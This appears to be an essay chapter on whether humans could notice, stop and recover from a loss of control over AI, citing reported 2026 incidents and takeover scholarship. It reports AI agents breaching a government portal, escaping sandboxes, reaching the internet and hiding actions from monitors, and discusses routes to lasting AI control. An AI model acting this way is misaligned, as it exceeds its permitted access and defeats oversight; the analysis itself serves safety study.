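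In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that this period will be long. By "normal" they mean that society will absorb AI at roughly the pace of earlier inventions and can control it by similar means. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

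Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the making of products and from diffusion, their adoption by people and organisations. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gave the example of large language models (the method), an AI code editor (the product) and people who use the editor to write simple apps (early adoption). A method can improve within months, but a hospital has to wait for a product, test it, satisfy regulators and rearrange its work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect diffusion in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what AI can do. Similarly, nearly forty years passed between the first electric power stations and large gains in factory productivity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors.

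Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to punish carelessness. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner later closed the taxi business, while Waymo, a more cautious competitor, expanded. Since nobody can foresee every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor would make resilience the main defence against catastrophe, by preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic restrictions based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, because these would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by leaving everyone dependent on a few approved suppliers.

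Finally, they treat control as a matter of design. An operator can limit what an AI system can reach, monitor it and build in fail-safes without having to outwit it. A fail-safe can work regardless of what caused the failure, as a lift's brakes do when its cable snaps.

The argument from slow diffusion is most convincing for loss of control through dependence and delegation, which can't spread faster than organisations adopt AI. It is less convincing for AI companies, which need nobody's approval to use their own models and can hand over much of their research to them within months, as Anthropic has. Slow adoption also doesn't protect an organisation from someone else's AI agent.

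*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Preparing to recover from failures is sensible on either view.

Even decades of warning would help only if people used them. To recover from a loss of control, they would have to:

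1. notice that AI systems are doing things nobody authorised, or that nobody can direct them any more;
2. agree that this matters enough to act;
3. be able to stop the systems;
4. be able to afford life without them;
5. restore what the systems changed or displaced.

The fourth step gets harder the longer the first two take. In the earlier example of a country growing dependent on AI, a shutdown stopped being worthwhile after about two years. A government that took eighteen months to notice the danger and another year to agree on a response would be about six months too late.

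### Noticing

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

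| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and copies files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

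OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. If it had not kept and searched those records, the government might never have known. OpenAI then wrote to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the company formally told the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australians learned of the breach later in September (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

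The 53-day delay did little harm here because the agent left no lasting access behind. The same delay would matter far more if the system were spreading. If the number of copies doubled every week, one copy would become about 190 in that time.

Anthropic was slow too. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests that went back to April. A company has more reason to watch a model during a test than at almost any other time, so it might take longer to notice breaches in ordinary use.

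OpenAI seems to have improved since. Its head of strategy, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounded if they used the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The size of the improvement depends on when those 48 hours began, since the comparable figure for Medicare is 83 days from the breach but 30 from its discovery.

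Better monitoring may still have gaps. That same month, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

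A search of the records would not reveal a passive loss of control, such as when an official stops understanding the orders she approves. Logs record the date and place of an unauthorised entry, but in the official's case they record only that she approved the orders.

### Agreeing that it matters

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Both views are reasonable. The agent had copied general statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. But the breach went unreported for twelve weeks, and one in a more sensitive system might have gone unreported for just as long.

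Official definitions would not have settled how serious the breach was. It would probably count as a loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It would not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because nobody had to make extreme sacrifices to end it. Stix and colleagues would presumably call it a deviation, their mildest degree of loss of control, which they reserve for events below the economic threshold at which US agencies treat a disaster as a national one.

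In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. On AI incident reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). This creates no new duty (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), although some news reports said that AI companies would now have to report misbehaving models immediately. Ministers also announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly, but it needs legislation, which the government plans for 2027. Until then, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure (Computertrends'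 *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*).

The review also suggested a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm, when it then does harm. On its own, this might encourage a company to keep quiet about what it found. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce that temptation.

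Nearly five months passed between the breach and the government's response. This was an easy case because the agent had clearly gone where it was not allowed, one company was responsible, and the victim was the government itself. If a country slowly became unable to run its tax office without AI, there would be no breach to detect, and the officials best placed to warn about it would be those who had approved each step.

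### Stopping the systems and doing without them

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic also paused some training that month. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again suspended training of its most capable models.

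The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, The Straits Times reported. In the meantime it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its ability to shut models down. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

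These pauses are good evidence that a company can halt even very capable AI systems on its own hardware. They are weaker evidence that companies will do so when it matters most, because the pauses were voluntary. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. A company with less money, or with a competitor a week behind it, might have decided differently.

The pauses also caused fairly little disruption. The September pause covered training and the company's internal use of its frontier models, which must have inconvenienced OpenAI's researchers, but customers could keep using the models already on sale. We therefore can't infer from the pauses whether a government could switch off AI that a country relied on. The closest thing to a test of this in OpenAI's recent history is the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which the company reversed within days when users who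 were attached to the model complained.

Companies therefore have good reason to look hard for faults during training, when fixing one can mean losing eleven days rather than shutting down a service that millions of people use.

### Restoring what the systems did

After the Medicare breach there was little to restore. The agent had created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had deleted data or taken login details. Services Australia's main task was to repair the portal. Repairs become harder as incidents multiply, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each might have to check its systems, perhaps without staff who know what to look for.

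Recovery would be much harder if an AI system were trying to survive. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops the system from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If a government contained an escaped system by cutting off networks, hidden copies might start running again when the networks were reconnected. To prevent this, people would have to find every copy first, keep the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks the last two options would be safest, but that governments would be unlikely to choose them unless the damage was already close to existential.

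The tools for recovery may also be unavailable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that prevention and recovery can depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, if a telephone company's engineers coordinate repairs over the company's own network, an outage also prevents them from coordinating the repair.

In a passive loss of control, there may be no rogue AI system to find and shut down. A power company could immediately take back decisions from an obedient AI system, but it would need years to train dispatchers to make those decisions well.

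### How far the 2026 cases generalise

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite these cases as evidence for their view. The harm was local, the companies stopped or contained the systems involved, and at least one company detected the next intrusion faster. These small failures exposed weaknesses while they were still easy to fix, and people have made aircraft and power stations safer in the same way. Anyone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible has to explain why people would learn so little from the smaller ones before it.

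The explanation might be that the later systems would resist being removed or switched off, and that many people would depend on them. The Medicare agent was gathering information for a task and does not seem to have tried to stay in the portal or avoid being switched off, so we can learn little from its case about how people would fare against a system that did. Few people depended on any of the systems the companies paused.

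We also know only about the incidents that somebody found. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar intrusions on Australian sites. That is reassuring about agents that leave clear traces, but the agents best at hiding would be missing from every company's count. The known cases therefore probably make recovery look easier than it is.

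### Plans for larger incidents

Some of the scientists who most fear a loss of control have moved closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of resilience. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues concluded from the growing number of incidents that preventing harm was not enough on its own, and they made societal resilience a separate research priority. Their ten principles for managing AI agents include interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it is working. They also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, companies needed stronger reasons to use the existing methods more than they needed new methods.

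Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or can get, enough resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. They think society would have to permanently keep this vulnerability from becoming a loss of control, with limits on the harm any trigger could do and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

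Stix and colleagues would limit where an organisation uses an AI system, what the system can reach and what it is allowed to do there. A system that orders a hospital's medicines, for example, has to see how much stock is left and place orders with suppliers. It doesn't need access to patients' letters or permission to edit the stock records that staff use to check its work. The hospital should also ask what else would fail if the orders stopped. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might talk poorly informed users into giving it more access, so the person who asks for an extra permission should perhaps not be the one who grants it.

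Gruetzemacher begins after such limits have failed. He adopts the safety report's definition of loss of control and plans only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible. He calls active losses of control adversarial, and those that result from how AI systems interact or how much people rely on them accidental. He matches each kind with three classes of response.

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Adversarial loss of control | Accidental loss of control |
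|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre disrupted | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems used against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on the speed of decisions, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Serious restrictions | Networks divided or shut down, computing power cut off, an international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national networks divided |
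| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Power and production shut down despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

The companies' responses to the 2026 incidents all resemble Class 0. Class 2 would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where people are about to lose power altogether. As a rule, he would use each class only when the incident threatened about as much damage as the response would cause.

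For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. US stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. Against an adversary, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level. Officials would keep every step in place until they had verified that the system was no longer a threat, because an adversary could wait for them to relax.

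Gruetzemacher's most useful proposal may be to prepare in advance so that the responses do less harm. If a country had reserves of food and medicine and could keep governing through a blackout, its leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown. In the earlier example, a shutdown that reduced output by 20% was not worthwhile, but it would be again if preparation cut the loss to 4%.

He also wants engineers to make some of the worst cases impossible for any AI system to cause, however intelligent. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Power stations could have physical switches that no software can bypass. He hopes such measures would close off the easiest paths to a decisive strategic advantage. They would work only if people kept control of the switches and authorisations, and an AI system that could not bypass these controls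 might still persuade someone to use them on its behalf.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges as a limitation. This limitation is large, since OpenAI took 53 days to notice the Medicare breach and another 30 to report it. The framework also leaves out how countries would coordinate, although no single country could contain a system that had spread across several.

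Circuit breakers are a poor fit for gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher classes as accidental, because they respond to sudden changes. US exchanges pause trading if the main share index falls 7% in a day, but a fall of 7% over five years would not trigger a pause. For a slow loss of control, a regulator could instead set a fixed minimum, such as a number of dispatchers qualified to run a power grid by hand, and step in when a company fell below it. Companies would probably ask for a lower minimum every year, because the dispatchers would be expensive and the grid would still be working.

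## Whether the loss can be permanent without a decisive advantage

Emergency plans and spare dispatchers help only if people can regain control. If no system dominates the world, the loss would be permanent only if something else made every attempt to regain control fail.

### The sceptic's objection

A sceptic could argue that the loss can't be permanent without a decisive strategic advantage. People who lost control would want it back, and they would have centuries to try strikes, sabotage, negotiation, new inventions and war. After each failure, others could try again without repeating the same mistakes. For the loss to be permanent, all of these attempts would have to fail, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Only a system or group of systems stronger than everyone who opposed it could ensure that, and it would then have a decisive strategic advantage.

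The sceptic can accept that AI systems might take permanent control by combining their strength, or by gaining a decisive advantage after people have lost control. The objection rules out only a permanent loss in which nobody ever holds such an advantage.

Gruetzemacher comes close to this view, because he links permanent loss of control to a decisive strategic advantage. He considers a loss very hard, but not impossible, to reverse if people have depended on AI for too long, have lost the skills to survive without it, or cannot agree to switch it off.

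The objection depends on three doubtful assumptions: that people would keep trying to regain control, that an attempt fails only if an opponent defeats it, and that an opponent that could defeat every attempt could also dominate the world.

### Holding out without dominating

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, asks when AI systems that gain power would leave people powerless. Bales distinguishes "power-to", the ability to do a wide range of things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If an AI system invented a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, it might earn a fortune and gain power-to, but the farmers who bought the water would gain power-to as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, since it relies on money and technology being useful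 for almost any goal. Showing that people would lose power as a result requires a further argument.

Bales describes three ways in which they could:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, for instance by forcing them to work.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, perhaps because AI systems have taken the land and energy they need.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

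Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to a loss of control, and people could live comfortably under it. Bales imagines AI systems that control most of the galaxy while humans keep most of Earth's resources. The systems might leave Earth alone because humans could still retaliate with their weapons after a surprise attack. Neither side could dominate the other, so nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage. But humans would have no say over the rest of the galaxy, and might never gain one.

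Defence is often easier than conquest, so an opponent may be able to defeat every attack without being able to dominate the world. North Korea's government has survived for more than 75 years against much stronger opponents, although it cannot dominate even its neighbours. A group of AI systems might be able to protect only its own data centres and power stations. People would have lost control of those systems for as long as the defences held, but they would still run their own affairs. For the loss to be permanent, the defences would have to withstand every weapon that people later invented.

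Bales gives several reasons why AI systems might not try to rule people. A system would want power over people if it needed their work or feared their interference. A weak system could not get this power, and a very strong one might have no use for it. Bales is unsure whether a system in between could be strong enough to overpower people and still gain from doing so. Force would also be risky, because people might retaliate with the help of other AI systems. If no single system dominated, people could ally with some systems against others, and a system that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it.

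He also suggests that AI systems might disempower people only temporarily, until the systems no longer needed human labour or feared human interference. But even if the systems then left people alone, people would not have regained control of them.

Much depends on the systems' goals. A trading system that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little reason to take over anything. If its goal is to make ever more money, with no limit on time or amount, it has a reason to keep acquiring resources and to prevent even slight interference. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited goals, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. In his footnotes he allows that many systems with modest goals might together do similar damage, but he leaves that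 possibility for other work.

### Carlsmith's chimpanzees

Joe Carlsmith considers many systems more directly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). One premise of his argument, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces it, is that some misaligned power-seeking will "scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering all of humanity". Because of the words "in aggregate", the premise can hold even if no single system could do this alone.

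Carlsmith compares people in such a world to chimpanzees today. No person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans. People have fought one another throughout history, and chimpanzees have gained nothing from it. So a group can have a lasting advantage over others without agreeing to use it.

He thinks humans would be in a similarly weak position if almost all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended and those systems drove most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition requires an intelligence explosion or a single leader.

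The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that people could be kept powerless without a single ruler, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, because humans collectively have enough of an advantage to defeat any chimpanzee rebellion. People would also have resources that chimpanzees lack. Carlsmith expects that by then people will have much better ways of detecting and restraining misbehaving AI, including AI systems that still do what people want. A system could outperform the best individual workers, he adds, without outperforming the best human organisations.

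### When people cannot agree to stop

People could also fail to regain control without anyone defeating them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 post by Andrew Critch, contains an earlier version of the production web story he later told with Russell. Critch describes processes that lead to much the same result whoever takes part, so replacing one manager or correcting one AI system changes very little.

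In terms of the RAND model of group decisions, people would still form a decisive coalition if they all agreed. Their loss of control would last only because they never agreed.

Carlsmith compares this problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later the problem was still unsolved, partly because polluters do not bear all the harm their emissions cause. Similarly, a company might profit from releasing a risky AI system while everyone else carried most of the risk. Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might come sooner than harm from emissions and be easier to trace to whoever was responsible. Competition also hasn't led drug companies to abandon safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and customers' expectations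 keep standards up.

Warnings might become rarer as agreement became more urgent. Carlsmith argues that more capable AI systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect. Developers might also correct what a system does without correcting its goals. If they penalised it for lying, for instance, it might learn to avoid only the lies they could catch. The many visible incidents of 2026 may therefore have come when agreement was unusually easy.

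The sceptic can reply that people who keep failing to agree will probably succeed eventually. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that governments agree to take back control. The probability that they still haven't agreed after 100 years is

0.98^100 ≈ 13%,

and after 200 years it is about 2%. But the chance of agreement might shrink as countries became more dependent on AI. If it started at 2% and fell by a twentieth every year, the yearly chances would add up to only 0.4 over the whole of the future. The probability that governments never agreed would then be about *e*^(−0.4), or 67%. Unlimited time helps little if each attempt is less likely to succeed than the one before.

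The chance of regaining control could also shrink because people stop wanting it back. Someone who grew up with AI in charge might not feel that anything was missing, just as few people today regret that they can't hunt for their food. Such a loss could last forever even if no opponent resisted people and nobody tried and failed to reverse it.

Whether such a loss is permanent depends on whose ability to reverse it counts. All governments acting together could undo it, but no government could do so alone. For a citizen who waited her whole life for them to agree, the loss would be permanent in practice.

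### When people no longer have the skills

People might agree to stop and then find that they could no longer do the work. Let a country's capacity to run itself without AI start at 100. While AI does the work, this capacity falls by 10% a year. Once the AI stops, people relearn and regain 5 points a year. The country has enough food, fuel and spare parts to wait two years, and it needs a capacity of 60 to survive after that. If it stops its AI after *n* years, it succeeds when

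100 × 0.9^*n* + 10 ≥ 60.

| Years before the AI stops | Capacity at that point | Capacity two years later | Can the country manage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 69 | Yes |
| 6 | 53 | 63 | Yes |
| 7 | 48 | 58 | No |
| 8 | 43 | 53 | No |

Between the sixth year and the seventh, the country loses another 5 points of capacity, and after that it cannot get through the two years, even though the AI systems have not become stronger or more hostile.

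Outside help would give the country more time to stop its AI. If neighbours could supply it for a third year, it could stop after seven years (48 + 15 = 63) but not after eight (43 + 15 = 58). If they could supply it for twelve years, it could recover even from a capacity of zero. Even without this help, the country could wait 13 years, but not 14, if its capacity decayed at only 5% a year. For the loss to be permanent, every society that could offer long-term help would have to be in much the same condition. This might happen if they had all adopted AI at about the same time.

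The example also assumes that people relearn only after the AI stops. If the systems were obedient, the country could keep them running while it trained people, and the two-year limit wouldn't matter. It could also take back one industry at a time. The limit would matter most if the systems were so dangerous that people had to stop them all at once. In that case, systems that understood the country's position could threaten to stop work, which would give them the collective advantage that the sceptic says a permanent loss requires. Lost skills alone would make the loss of control permanent only if people never retrained, perhaps because a country that paid for training fell behind its competitors.

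### When a shock hits a weakened society

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. A society might survive manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption or declining trust on its own, but together they could weaken it until an event it would once have withstood made it collapse.

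In the skills example, a cyberattack that destroyed 15 points of capacity after two years of AI use would leave the country with 66, still enough to run itself. After five years, the same attack would leave it with 44. Two years of relearning would raise that only to 54, so the attack would prevent a recovery that had still been possible.

The shock could start small. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to AI. In complex, tightly connected systems, small failures can interact and cause a disaster even when every part seems to work as intended. For example, a brief disruption to a finely tuned supply chain could set off a series of failures that brings down the whole chain.

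Kasirzadeh gives a good reason to fear a catastrophe even without a dominant AI system, but a collapse might not leave AI in charge. A collapse that destroyed the power grid and the chip factories would also stop the AI systems. The survivors would be poor and few, but they would control whatever they rebuilt. They would remain powerless only if AI systems could repair their own infrastructure while society collapsed, and systems that capable would have a large advantage over the survivors.

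### The East India Company and the oil states

No historical case can prove that a loss of control is permanent, but the East India Company's history shows how people lost control to an organisation that was weak at first, and what ended its rule. English merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 about 3,000 of its troops, most of them Indian, defeated the far larger army of the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, largely because the Company had conspired with one of his commanders and with local bankers. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which helped pay for a larger army.

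The Company was then far too weak to conquer India. Two rivals, Mysore and the Marathas, each defeated its troops in later battles but did not stay united against it. The Company conquered Mysore in 1799 and broke the Marathas' power by 1818, about sixty years after Plassey. It gained its advantage only after a period when its opponents could probably have stopped it by working together.

The Company's rule did not last. Parliament increased its supervision from 1773 onwards, and after a major uprising in 1857 the British government took over the rule of India. Indians did not regain control until 1947, 190 years after Plassey. Throughout its rule the Company depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and lenders, and on a government in London that could abolish it. The comparison is reassuring only while AI also depends on people. AI systems might eventually need no human workers, and there might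 be no outside government able to step in.

Oil states are a test of whether people can regain influence over a government that does not need their taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, authoritarian governments with a lot of oil have been less likely to give way to democracy than those without it. But their people are not always powerless. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers helped bring the country's oil exports to a halt, and the Shah left Iran in January 1979. He had still needed people to pump the oil, whereas a government that lived on the income of automated companies might not need even those workers.

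### What could hold an outcome in place

Human regimes eventually end because their leaders die, their successors want different things and their subordinates disobey. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could overcome all three problems. An institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places and repair any damaged copy. AI systems that shared those goals could do its work without aging, and the institution could test each new system against an archived original. It might then pursue the same goals for millions of years, or even trillions.

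Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error in a particular place by the end of the year. If the institution restores the version that at least two copies share, the chance of an error surviving in that place is about three in a million. More copies would reduce this chance further.

But the institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. That would amount to a decisive advantage, so their argument supports the sceptic. Riedel's own definition of lock-in, in *What is lock-in*, requires an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time.

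Holden Karnofsky, who made the argument from numbers of copies, is cautious about lock-in. He once argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he counts the claim about stability among the weakest parts of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

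A loss of control might need much less stability than this. *What is lock-in* also gives a broader definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. "Humans are not in control" is such a property, and it could hold while everything else changed. AI systems could replace one another and abandon their old goals, and companies could rise and fall, without people regaining control. Similarly, human empires have come and gone without benefiting chimpanzees. But many changes of this kind would also give people many opportunities to regain control. The loss would last only if people were too weak, divided or uninterested to use them.

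### Whether automated AI research would produce a single leader

All of this would matter less if one system or company soon gained a decisive advantage. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that automated AI research could create such an advantage, because the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform the others.

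The paper models the improvement of AI software after AI has fully taken over the research. If *A* is the quality of the software, then

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β* + 1).

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the ratio *r* = *λ* ÷ *β* is above 1, each improvement helps the AI researchers find the next one sooner, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the improvements can make up for, and progress slows down.

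Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, taken from earlier research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The paper cites a finding from May 2026 that open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose, in the same model, that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, four months behind. At the start, the leader is less than one doubling ahead, so its software is less than twice as good. After 17 months, the leader has completed nine doublings, while the rival is where the leader was after 13 months, with four doublings complete and the fifth underway. The leader's software is now between 16 and 32 times as good, although the rival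 is still only four months behind.

If *r* were below 1, a four-month lead would matter less and less. The estimates of *r* are too uncertain to rule this out. They come from three areas of AI research, and in two the plausible range extends below 1. They also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may make software research look more productive than it was.

Other things could slow the leader down. Experiments may need ever more computing power, and training a large model can take three months or longer. A company with much better software would still have to build weapons, factories or robots before it could dominate the world, and its rivals might copy its methods in the meantime. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They say the gains from automated research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence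 explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

Governments might also restrain the leader by limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow, which Chan and colleagues suggest they could do. But they warn that a government could abuse such a power to slow every company except a favoured one, which would create the single leader that the limit is meant to prevent.

If a single leader emerged and controlled its AI, most people would lose power to other humans. If the leader did not control its AI, the result would be close to Bostrom's original scenario.

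An intelligence explosion could also make a loss of control more lasting without producing a leader. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to understand and respond. Several companies could accelerate together while none got far ahead. In the skills example, if capacity fell by 30% a year instead of 10%, the country would have to stop its AI after one year, because two years would be too late (49 + 10 = 59).

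### What would make each route permanent

The four routes differ in how much they depend on an opponent that can defeat people. The table covers the case where no single system ever has a decisive advantage.

| Route | What would make the loss permanent | Would that be a collective advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | The copies keep a common goal and can run and repair their own chips and power supply without people | Yes, if they can also override people. If they can only defend themselves, people lose control of the copies but not of their own affairs |
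| Persuasion | AI systems shape what each new generation knows, so people never decide to act | Yes, if the systems can reliably keep people from acting. No, if people freely choose to leave AI in charge |
| Economic dependence | Stopping always costs more than people can bear, and nobody outside can support them while they rebuild | No, if the systems have no goals. Yes, if they could together threaten to stop work |
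| Delegated decisions | People forget how to make the decisions, and competition or lack of interest keeps them from relearning | No, if the systems still obey. Yes, if they can together block every attempt to take the decisions back |
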